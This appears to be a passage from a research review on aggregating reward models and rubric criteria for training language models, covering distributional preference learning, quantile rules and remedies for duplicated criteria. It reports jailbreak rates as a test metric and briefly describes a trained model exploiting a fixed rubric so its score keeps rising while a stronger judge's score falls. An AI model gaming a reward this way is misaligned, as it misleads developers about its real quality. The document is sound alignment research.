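Another approach is to train a single reward model that returns a range of possible scores for each response. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) tested this in *Distributional Preference Learning*, using the HH-RLHF data. Half of the labels record which response was more helpful and honest, and half record which was more harmless, but the training didn't distinguish between the two kinds. For each response, the model learned either a normal distribution of scores or a categorical distribution, which assigns probabilities to a fixed set of scores. A response that is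 helpful but harmful should get a wide distribution, because the two kinds of label conflict.

Siththaranjan and colleagues then scored each response by the 0.01 quantile of its distribution. They tested this with jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which a reward model scores the harmful response higher than the safe one.

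| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Single score | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Single score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 0.01 quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical distribution | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical distribution, 0.01 quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

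A lower quantile made a clear difference here, unlike in Williams's study. The fairest comparison is probably with the single-score model trained on both kinds of label, whose rate of 25.1% was lower than that of either distributional model without the quantile. Using the lower quantile of the categorical model still roughly halved that rate, though its helpfulness accuracy was two percentage points lower. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only the reward models and did not train a chatbot on the cautious scores. They also chose prompts on which helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, where a cautious rule should matter most.

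With no list of models, a developer can't change the result by adding a model, but can still change it through the mix of labels. A principle's influence now depends on its share of the comparisons, so collecting extra labels for "be truthful" when "do not lie" is already in the data gives honesty more weight.

The effect can be gradual. The 0.01 quantile of a normal distribution is 2.33 standard deviations below its mean. Suppose a response should score 10 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and the fitted distribution has the mean and standard deviation of those scores, weighted by each principle's share of the labels. The quantile is −6.6, lower than either score, if half of the labels concern harmlessness, and 4.4 if only 5% do. A quantile taken directly over the two weighted scores would be 0 in both cases.

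The method can also help check whether merging principles would hide a conflict. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in learned scores came from differences between responses and how much from disagreement about each response. With the normal distributions, the share from differences between responses was 89% when the labels concerned only helpfulness, 77% when they concerned only harmlessness, and 53% when they concerned both. A developer could pool the labels for two principles and look for a similar drop. If there is none, the principles are more likely to be near-duplicates.

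*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) repeats this kind of jailbreak test with other methods and makes reward values comparable before calculating a lower quantile. A quantile over separate ethical models needs the same step.

### Later tests of nonlinear rules

*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) reports that most work on training with several rewards still reduces them to one number, often by a fixed weighted sum. GDPO, a recent method in its overview, normalizes each reward's training signal separately before adding the signals together. This resembles the version of variance voting that normalizes each theory separately, so splitting a principle in two could give each part as much influence as the whole principle had.

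Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, found that a nonlinear rule changed a trained model's behaviour. They trained Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, on the sum of a helpfulness score and a transformed harmlessness score. The transformation doubled negative harmlessness scores and replaced each positive score r with the natural logarithm of r + 1, so −3 became −6 and 3 became about 1.39.

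A larger model compared the new model's responses with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, the new model won 75% of the comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. If ties count as half a win, the harmlessness figure is 61%. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues removed the logarithm and kept the doubling, harmlessness fell slightly and helpfulness rose slightly. That simpler version is the rule suggested earlier for Sophie's chicken dinner, applied to one reward.

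Maura-Rivero and colleagues' test was better suited than Williams's to finding a difference, because they used two objectives that often conflict and judged each separately. But they also tuned the transformation to maximize the win rate on validation data, and compared it with an equally weighted sum. Some of the gain may have come from giving harmlessness more weight, which a linear rule could also do.

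*Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that several nonlinear rules consistently made PPO perform worse, because they conflicted with how PPO limits the size of each update. Those rules combined the training losses for separate objectives, but Williams combined the scores into one reward before PPO began, so the same failure need not occur there.

Other papers identify problems with the weighted sum. *C-MORAL* (2026), a paper on designing molecules, prefers a geometric mean or a soft minimum because a plain average lets the model maximize one easy property while violating another. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) shows that, under mild assumptions about correlation, adding scores linearly shrinks the differences in reward between responses, which the model learns from. For example, if twelve scores each have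 a variance of 1 and every pair has a correlation of 0.3, their average has a variance of (1 + 11 × 0.3)/12, or about 0.36.

### The missing experiment

No study found so far varies the number or grain of ethical reward models while keeping their moral content fixed. *C3AI* (2025) comes fairly close. It compares a model trained on principles sampled at random from Anthropic's full list of 58 with one trained on 15 principles that a statistical method selected from the same list. But the selection changed the principles' content as well as their number, and the models were trained directly on pairs of responses, without separate reward models. Random sampling still raises the same counting problem, because if ten of the 58 principles repeated a theme, that theme would guide about 17% of the comparisons.

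*STAGE* (2026) compares a new training method with two baselines that differ in how finely they divide the scoring. In one, a language model gives each response a single score for 15 criteria together. In the other, it scores each criterion separately, and a formula averages the scores with equal weights. Neither baseline uses a cautious rule.

A direct test could start with one reward model for each of six ethical views, all scored on a common scale with a shared zero. *MoralReason* suggests that such rewards can influence behaviour for at least some views. Training shifted models towards utilitarian and deontological reasoning, but the virtue-ethical reward produced no improvement, apparently because the starting model already leaned towards virtue ethics.

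The experimenter would then change the list in several ways. At α = 1/3 with equal weighting, the rank formula makes specific predictions:

| Change | Models | Score that sets the quantile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | Second-lowest |
| Retrain one model with a new random seed | 6 | Second-lowest |
| Add one near-copy | 7 | Third-lowest |
| Add two or three near-copies | 8 or 9 | Third-lowest |
| Split one view into two versions | 7 | Third-lowest |
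| Merge two views | 5 | Second-lowest |

The retrained model shows how much results vary by chance. Each change should also be tested with credence weighting, under which near-copies should have almost no effect but splits and mergers still could. Running every version with the mean and CVaR as well would test whether the quantile is the most sensitive to an added copy.

An experimenter could do much of this without a new language model by generating 16 responses to each prompt, scoring them with every reward model, and counting how often each change to the list alters the top response. Since the responses stay the same, even a small effect would be easy to see. The prompts should include many on which the ethical views conflict, and a sample of ordinary requests to show how often such conflicts arise in practice.

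The changes with the largest effects would then justify full training runs, with several random seeds for each list. Judges should rate the resulting responses by each view separately and record how often a response is seriously wrong according to at least one view. An overall win rate could hide the cases that a cautious rule is supposed to prevent.

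## Studies of duplicate criteria in reward rubrics, and the remedies tested

Developers who train language models on rubrics already face the copying problem. A rubric is a list of criteria for judging responses to a prompt. Another language model, the judge, decides whether a response meets each criterion, and the reward is usually the share of the available points that the response earns. Language models also write many of these rubrics, and they tend to repeat criteria.

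In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical rubrics averaging about 30 criteria. One rubric is for a question about the age at which children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation. Three of its 16 criteria reward saying that the injury becomes rarer after about age five. A response can therefore earn credit for that fact three times, just as a view with three reward models counts three times under equal weighting.

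### How often criteria repeat each other

Two criteria can agree about most responses without being duplicates, because good responses tend to meet both. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, tried to distinguish this kind of agreement from duplication. They collected verdicts on 48 responses to each prompt and fitted a model from educational testing in which each response has a hidden overall quality, and each criterion has a difficulty and a sensitivity to quality. They flagged pairs of criteria whose verdicts agreed more than quality could explain, and did the same with simulated verdicts that contained no duplication.

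| Rubrics | Similar wording, real | Similar wording, simulated | Dissimilar wording, real | Dissimilar wording, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 23.5% | 11.6% | 3.9% | 4.2% |
| Science | 20.2% | 12.2% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| RaR Science | 13.7% | 10.3% | 3.1% | 2.7% |
| RubricBench | 16.4% | 10.7% | 3.4% | 4.1% |

Each figure is the share of pairs flagged as redundant. Pairs of similarly worded criteria were flagged more often than the simulation would predict, but about four in five were not flagged, so similar wording is a weak guide to redundancy. The test probably missed some redundant pairs because it had only 48 responses per prompt and excluded any criterion that all the responses met or all failed.

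To test for redundancy, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, removed a few criteria at random from each rubric in a training set, retrained the reward model and measured how often it picked the preferred response. Accuracy was 95.65% with the full rubrics and never changed by more than 0.42 percentage points. They conclude that many criteria are redundant. But their reward model reads the whole rubric and then chooses a response, without adding up points, so deleting a repeated criterion doesn't change any weights. Accuracy would also hold steady if the model could usually find the better response with little help from the rubric.

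Duplicate criteria can make a worse response score higher. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes two responses to a question about longer hours. One explains the benefits and drawbacks. The other is less informative but makes a recommendation, which three overlapping criteria reward. If the rubric had one criterion for benefits, one for drawbacks and those three, the responses would score 2/5 and 3/5. If it counted the recommendation only once, they would score 2/3 and 1/3. The paper presents the case as an illustration and doesn't estimate how often such reversals happen.

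### From a sum to a quantile

These studies mostly add up points, and none of them uses a quantile. What carries over is easiest to see when each verdict is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Let F be the share of the rubric's weight on criteria that a response fails. Then

mean = 1 − F

CVaR(α) = 1 − F/α if F is less than α, and 0 otherwise

lower quantile = 1 if F is less than α, and 0 otherwise

Repeating a criterion affects the mean, CVaR and the quantile by changing F, the weighted share of criteria that a response fails. Suppose a response fails three of ten equally weighted criteria and α is 0.3. Adding a copy of a criterion it passes lowers F from 0.3 to 0.273. The mean then rises from 0.70 to 0.73, CVaR from 0 to 0.09, and the quantile from 0 to 1.

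In the longer-hours case, a quantile at α = 0.5 makes the same mistake as the sum, giving the informative response 0 and the other 1. Counting the recommendation only once reverses those scores. At α = 0.3, both responses get 0 with or without the duplicate. An accuracy figure from summed rubrics is therefore a poor guide to how a duplicate affects a quantile, which may not change at all or may change by its full range.

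A developer is unlikely to apply a quantile directly to yes/no verdicts, because many responses would tie and training relies on differences between their scores. It would make more sense to give each ethical view its own rubric, add up the points within it, and apply the quantile across views. Repeating a criterion would then distort only that view's score, whereas listing a view twice would distort how much weight each view gets in the quantile.

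### Removing exact duplicates, and the case against merging

The simplest remedy is to delete criteria whose text is identical. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, had a language model write criteria in five roles (user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist) and rate the importance of each criterion from 1 to 3. The researchers then pooled the lists and deleted exact repeats, keeping the first occurrence and its rating. If the same criterion is rated differently in two roles, the rating kept depends on which role comes first.

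Fu and colleagues deliberately did not merge similar criteria. They argue that when several roles independently write much the same criterion, their agreement may indicate that it matters, and merging would discard that evidence. A language model that decides which criteria to merge may also introduce biases.

They tested this by having a language model consolidate the lists. With three Qwen2.5 models, consolidation lowered accuracy by 5.0 to 6.5 points on RewardBench-2, a benchmark for reward models, and by 8.0 to 13.2 points on JudgeBench, a benchmark for language models that act as judges. With two GPT-OSS models, accuracy fell by more than 12 points on both benchmarks. But the consolidating model also removed criteria it classified as conflicting, so the experiment doesn't isolate how much of the loss came from merging.

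Another of their comparisons suggests that near-duplicates do limited harm when criteria are summed. With the smallest Qwen2.5 model, a general prompt for writing a rubric gave 40.3% accuracy on RewardBench-2. Pooling the lists from five runs of that prompt gave 43.9%, although the lists presumably overlapped heavily. Using the five roles gave 51.2%.

Agreement among roles is stronger evidence that a criterion is important when the roles choose their criteria independently. Suppose each role includes an important criterion with probability 0.8 and an unimportant one with probability 0.4. If three roles choose independently and all include a criterion, the odds that it is important rise eightfold, but they only double if the three always make the same choices. Fu and colleagues' roles are prompts to a single language model, so the real increase is probably somewhere in between.

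For ethical reward models, the argument is stronger across ethical views than within one. Suppose utilitarian, deontological and virtue-ethical models each have a credence of 0.2, and all give a lie a low score. Low scores then have a total credence of 0.6, which a quantile or CVaR takes into account. Merging the three into one honesty model with a credence of 0.2 would lose that agreement. Several honesty criteria on the deontological list are weaker evidence because they all come from one view.

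Merging criteria can also make a rubric look better than it is. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) introduced defects into 60 expert-written rubrics. One defect, merging separate criteria into compound ones, raised a measure of the criteria's relevance. Average relevance may therefore mislead developers who use it to decide whether to merge criteria.

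### Dropping similar criteria together

Yang, Guo and colleagues mainly aimed to stop language models from exploiting a fixed rubric. They trained with a weaker judge and periodically had a stronger one grade responses to other benchmarks. In one medical run, the score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while the score from the weaker judge kept rising.

Their remedy, rubric dropout, leaves a random part of the rubric out of the reward at each training step. The reward scores all responses to the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, always at least three. Late in training, the stronger judge scored an 8-billion-parameter model 2.0 points higher on medical questions and 7.0 points higher on science questions with about half the criteria left out than without dropout.

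Near-copies of a criterion can defeat this method. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each is independently left out 50% of the time, all three are left out only 12.5% of the time. *Block dropout* keeps or drops them as a group, so the requirement is left out 50% of the time.

To form the blocks, Yang, Guo and colleagues converted each criterion's text into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They linked pairs whose vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.62, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. Each connected cluster became a block unless it was too large. A threshold of 0.60 had often grouped criteria that merely shared a topic. There is no standard threshold. Aich and colleagues use 0.8 in their measure of redundancy, but thresholds may not be comparable when researchers build the vectors differently.

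Block dropout beat independent dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points, but five of the comparisons used only one run of each method. The sixth, on medical questions with a 4-billion-parameter model, used two runs of each, and the reported gain of 2.8 points comes from only the later run of each. Averaging each method's two runs reduces the gain to about 0.9 points. The two runs of independent dropout differed by 3.1 points, which is more than any of the six gains.

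The text-based blocks were imperfect too. In the rubric about nursemaid's elbow, two criteria require the same peak age range but are in different blocks. In a rubric about rolling a die, one block combines two different requirements: listing the six outcomes and using correct terminology.

Block dropout makes repetition harder to exploit, but even perfect blocks would not correct the extra weight of repeated criteria. Yang, Guo and colleagues show that, before rewards are standardized, dropout on average shrinks every criterion's contribution by the same proportion, so a requirement that appears three times still has three times the influence.

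### Weighting criteria by importance

Yang, Pan and colleagues had a language model compare every pair of criteria and choose the one that mattered more for the prompt. They presented each pair in both orders. If the two answers agreed, they recorded a fixed ratio, such as 3 to 1; otherwise they recorded 1 to 1. They then used the principal eigenvector of the table of comparisons to calculate the weights that best fitted all the ratios. If the answers were too inconsistent, they prompted the model to reconsider them.

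Compared with equal weighting, these weights raised accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 points on six benchmarks. They also generally produced better models when used in training. The researchers chose the ratio and the consistency threshold separately for each benchmark, which may have inflated the accuracy gains.

Importance weights only slow the effect of copies. Suppose a rubric has one criterion for accuracy and one for tone, and the model judges accuracy three times as important, so the weights are 0.75 and 0.25. If a developer adds a copy of the tone criterion, the model will presumably judge the two copies equally important and accuracy three times as important as either. The weights become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so tone's total rises from 0.25 to 0.4. With four tone criteria, tone would outweigh accuracy.

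The same experiments included RRD-WU, a method that gives correlated criteria less weight without judging their importance. It improved on equal weighting by an average of 1.7 points, compared with 2.6 for importance weights. Overlap therefore seems to cause a fair part of equal weighting's errors. But criteria can also be correlated because they all reflect quality. Similarly, two ethical views may agree on nearly every ordinary request but disagree about the rare case that involves lying, so a developer who relies on correlation could treat them as duplicates where their disagreement matters most.

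Yazdani and colleagues replace the sum with their testing model's estimate of a response's quality, and use that estimate as the reward. Their method assumes that verdicts are independent once quality is known, so it would count a repeated criterion as new evidence. It also assumes that all the criteria measure a single quality, so it is unsuitable for combining rival ethical views.

Weights written by people can also be wrong. Aich and colleagues found that 10 of 48 expert-written rubrics gave more weight to criteria that a panel considered less essential. The panel was a language model playing expert roles, so either the panel or the rubric writers could be mistaken.

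### Weighting responses by similarity

Procaccia and colleagues' remedy deals with near-duplicates without sorting them into groups. It modifies how a developer fits a reward model to comparisons. The standard method chooses the scores r that minimize

−Σ p(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ r(x)²

where p(x, y) is the share of comparisons in which annotators prefer response x to response y, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large scores. Procaccia and colleagues give each response a weight w and minimize

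−Σ w(x) w(y) p(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x) r(x)²

A response's weight is the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other response in the data. In their illustration, the space is a square with sides of length 1, and the data contain responses at three of its corners, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy 0.1 away from the third response reduces that response's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy a weight of 0.395. Together, these two weights total 0.42, not far above the original 0.375, and the other two weights barely change.

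They prove that adding a close enough copy changes the learned scores very little, provided that annotators' own scores change gradually between similar responses. The weighted method ranks responses by their average win rate against weighted opponents. In the earlier example, duplicating response c put b ahead of a. Under the weighted method, if a, b and c began with equal weights, the copies of c would split c's weight and a would stay ahead.

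Procaccia and colleagues ran a small case study with the prompt "Describe Paris". A language model wrote descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, descriptions that focused on romance had the highest average score, but adding near-copies to the data put art first. Under the weighted method, adding near-copies barely changed the averages. The example was built to show that the problem can occur, and Procaccia and colleagues don't claim that it is common.

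These clones are the responses being judged, not the judges, so two utilitarian reward models trained this way would still count as two in an equally weighted quantile. Applying the idea to reward models requires a measure of the distance between them, such as the difference between their scores on a set of test responses.

### The remedies on one list of ethical models

The earlier example with utilitarian (U), deontological (D) and virtue-ethical (V) models can show how these remedies differ. The developer has a credence of one third in each view and sets α at 0.3, but the list now includes an exact copy and a near-copy of the utilitarian model.

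| Model | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| U | 9 | 5 |
| Exact copy of U | 9 | 5 |
| Near-copy of U | 8.9 | 5.1 |
| D | 1 | 4 |
| V | 6 | 5 |

With one model per view, the lower quantile favours B by 4 to 1, so a remedy for copying should restore that result. In the table below, block dropout leaves out one of the utilitarian block, D and V at random, ignoring the minimum of three. The importance weights give D twice the weight of each other model. The similarity weights place each model on a line from −5 to 5 according to how far it scores A above B. The family budgets give each view a third of the weight to divide among its models.

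| Remedy | Weight of D | Quantile, A | Quantile, B | Remaining arbitrary choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 6 | 5 | How many models to train |
| Delete exact duplicates | 0.25 | 6 | 5 | What counts as identical |
| Block dropout | 0, 0.25 or 0.50 | Varies | Varies | Similarity threshold |
| Importance weights | 0.33 | 1 | 4 | Ratio, and who judges importance |
| Similarity weights | 0.40 | 1 | 4 | Distance measure and range |
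| Family budgets | 0.33 | 1 | 4 | Family boundaries |

Deleting the exact copy does not restore B, because the near-copy still keeps D's weight below 0.3. Block dropout favours B only when it drops the utilitarian block, and favours A in the other two cases. The importance weights restore B, but one more copy of U would lower D's weight to 2/7 and A would win again.

The similarity weights handle any number of close copies, but the result depends on the range of possible scores. If the line runs only from −3 to 4, the range the models cover, D's weight falls from 0.40 to 0.29 and A wins by 6 to 5. These weights also ignore credence, so a badly trained model would get a large share of the weight just because it disagrees with all the others. Using similarity only to divide a view's existing credence among its models would be safer.

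### Family budgets and where families begin

A family budget assigns credence to a group of models as a whole, so adding a model to the group only divides that credence further. This doesn't require a measure of similarity, but someone has to decide which models belong together, and no principle for individuating theories settles every case.

Suppose the developer groups U and D as "act-centred" views, with a combined credence of two thirds, and leaves V alone as a "character-centred" view. Another developer might group D and V as non-utilitarian views. The next table compares dividing a family's credence equally among its models with averaging their scores before taking the quantile. Each cell gives the quantile for A, then for B.

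| Families | Divide the budget equally | Average the scores first |
|---|---|---|
| U, D and V separate | 1 and 4 | 1 and 4 |
| U with D, V separate | 6 and 5 | 6 and 4.78 |
| D with V, U separate | 1 and 4 | 3.5 and 4.5 |

With the act-centred grouping, A wins under both methods because the three utilitarian models outnumber D in their shared family. The budget protects V, but not D, from the copies.

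The developer can fix this by dividing the act-centred budget first between utilitarianism and deontology, then among the models. This restores D's one-third share. If the developer doesn't average any scores, B wins by 4 to 1, and the outer boundary no longer affects the result. But if the developer averages the scores within the act-centred family, A still wins, by 4.98 to 4.52, because averaging reduces the effect of D's score. Budgets can therefore be independent of broad family boundaries as long as each view has its own credence, but averaging across views makes the result depend on those boundaries.

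Averaging makes sense for models meant to represent the same view, since it reduces their random errors. POW3R, a rubric method that both Yazdani and colleagues and Yang, Guo and colleagues used for comparison, does something similar by averaging within categories of criteria and then across them. Yang, Guo and colleagues could not test this averaging because their rubrics had no category labels. They tested only POW3R's other feature, which gives more weight to criteria on which responses differ, and it performed slightly worse than ordinary training.

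A developer who can't justify one set of families can report results under several. In the table above, B wins under two of the three groupings, and the winner depends on whether deontology shares a budget with utilitarianism. For a whole dataset, the developer could usefully report the share of prompts on which regrouping changes the top response. Training still needs a single reward, so the developer could send those prompts to people for review or leave them out of training.

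In a related check on ordinary rubrics, Yazdani and colleagues split each rubric into random halves and ranked the same responses with each half. When they scored responses by adding up points, Kendall's τ between the two rankings was only 0.12 to 0.27, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones. Without ties, a τ of 0.27 would mean the halves agreed on about 63% of pairs of responses. The rankings depended heavily on which criteria were in the list, even though the criteria were supposed to measure the same thing.

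Random halves are less useful for a short list of ethical models. With five models, each half would have only two or three, so a quantile at α = 0.3 would be the lowest score. Groupings that people defend would be more informative, and the developer should choose them before seeing the results, because it is easy to find a grouping that supports a preferred answer.
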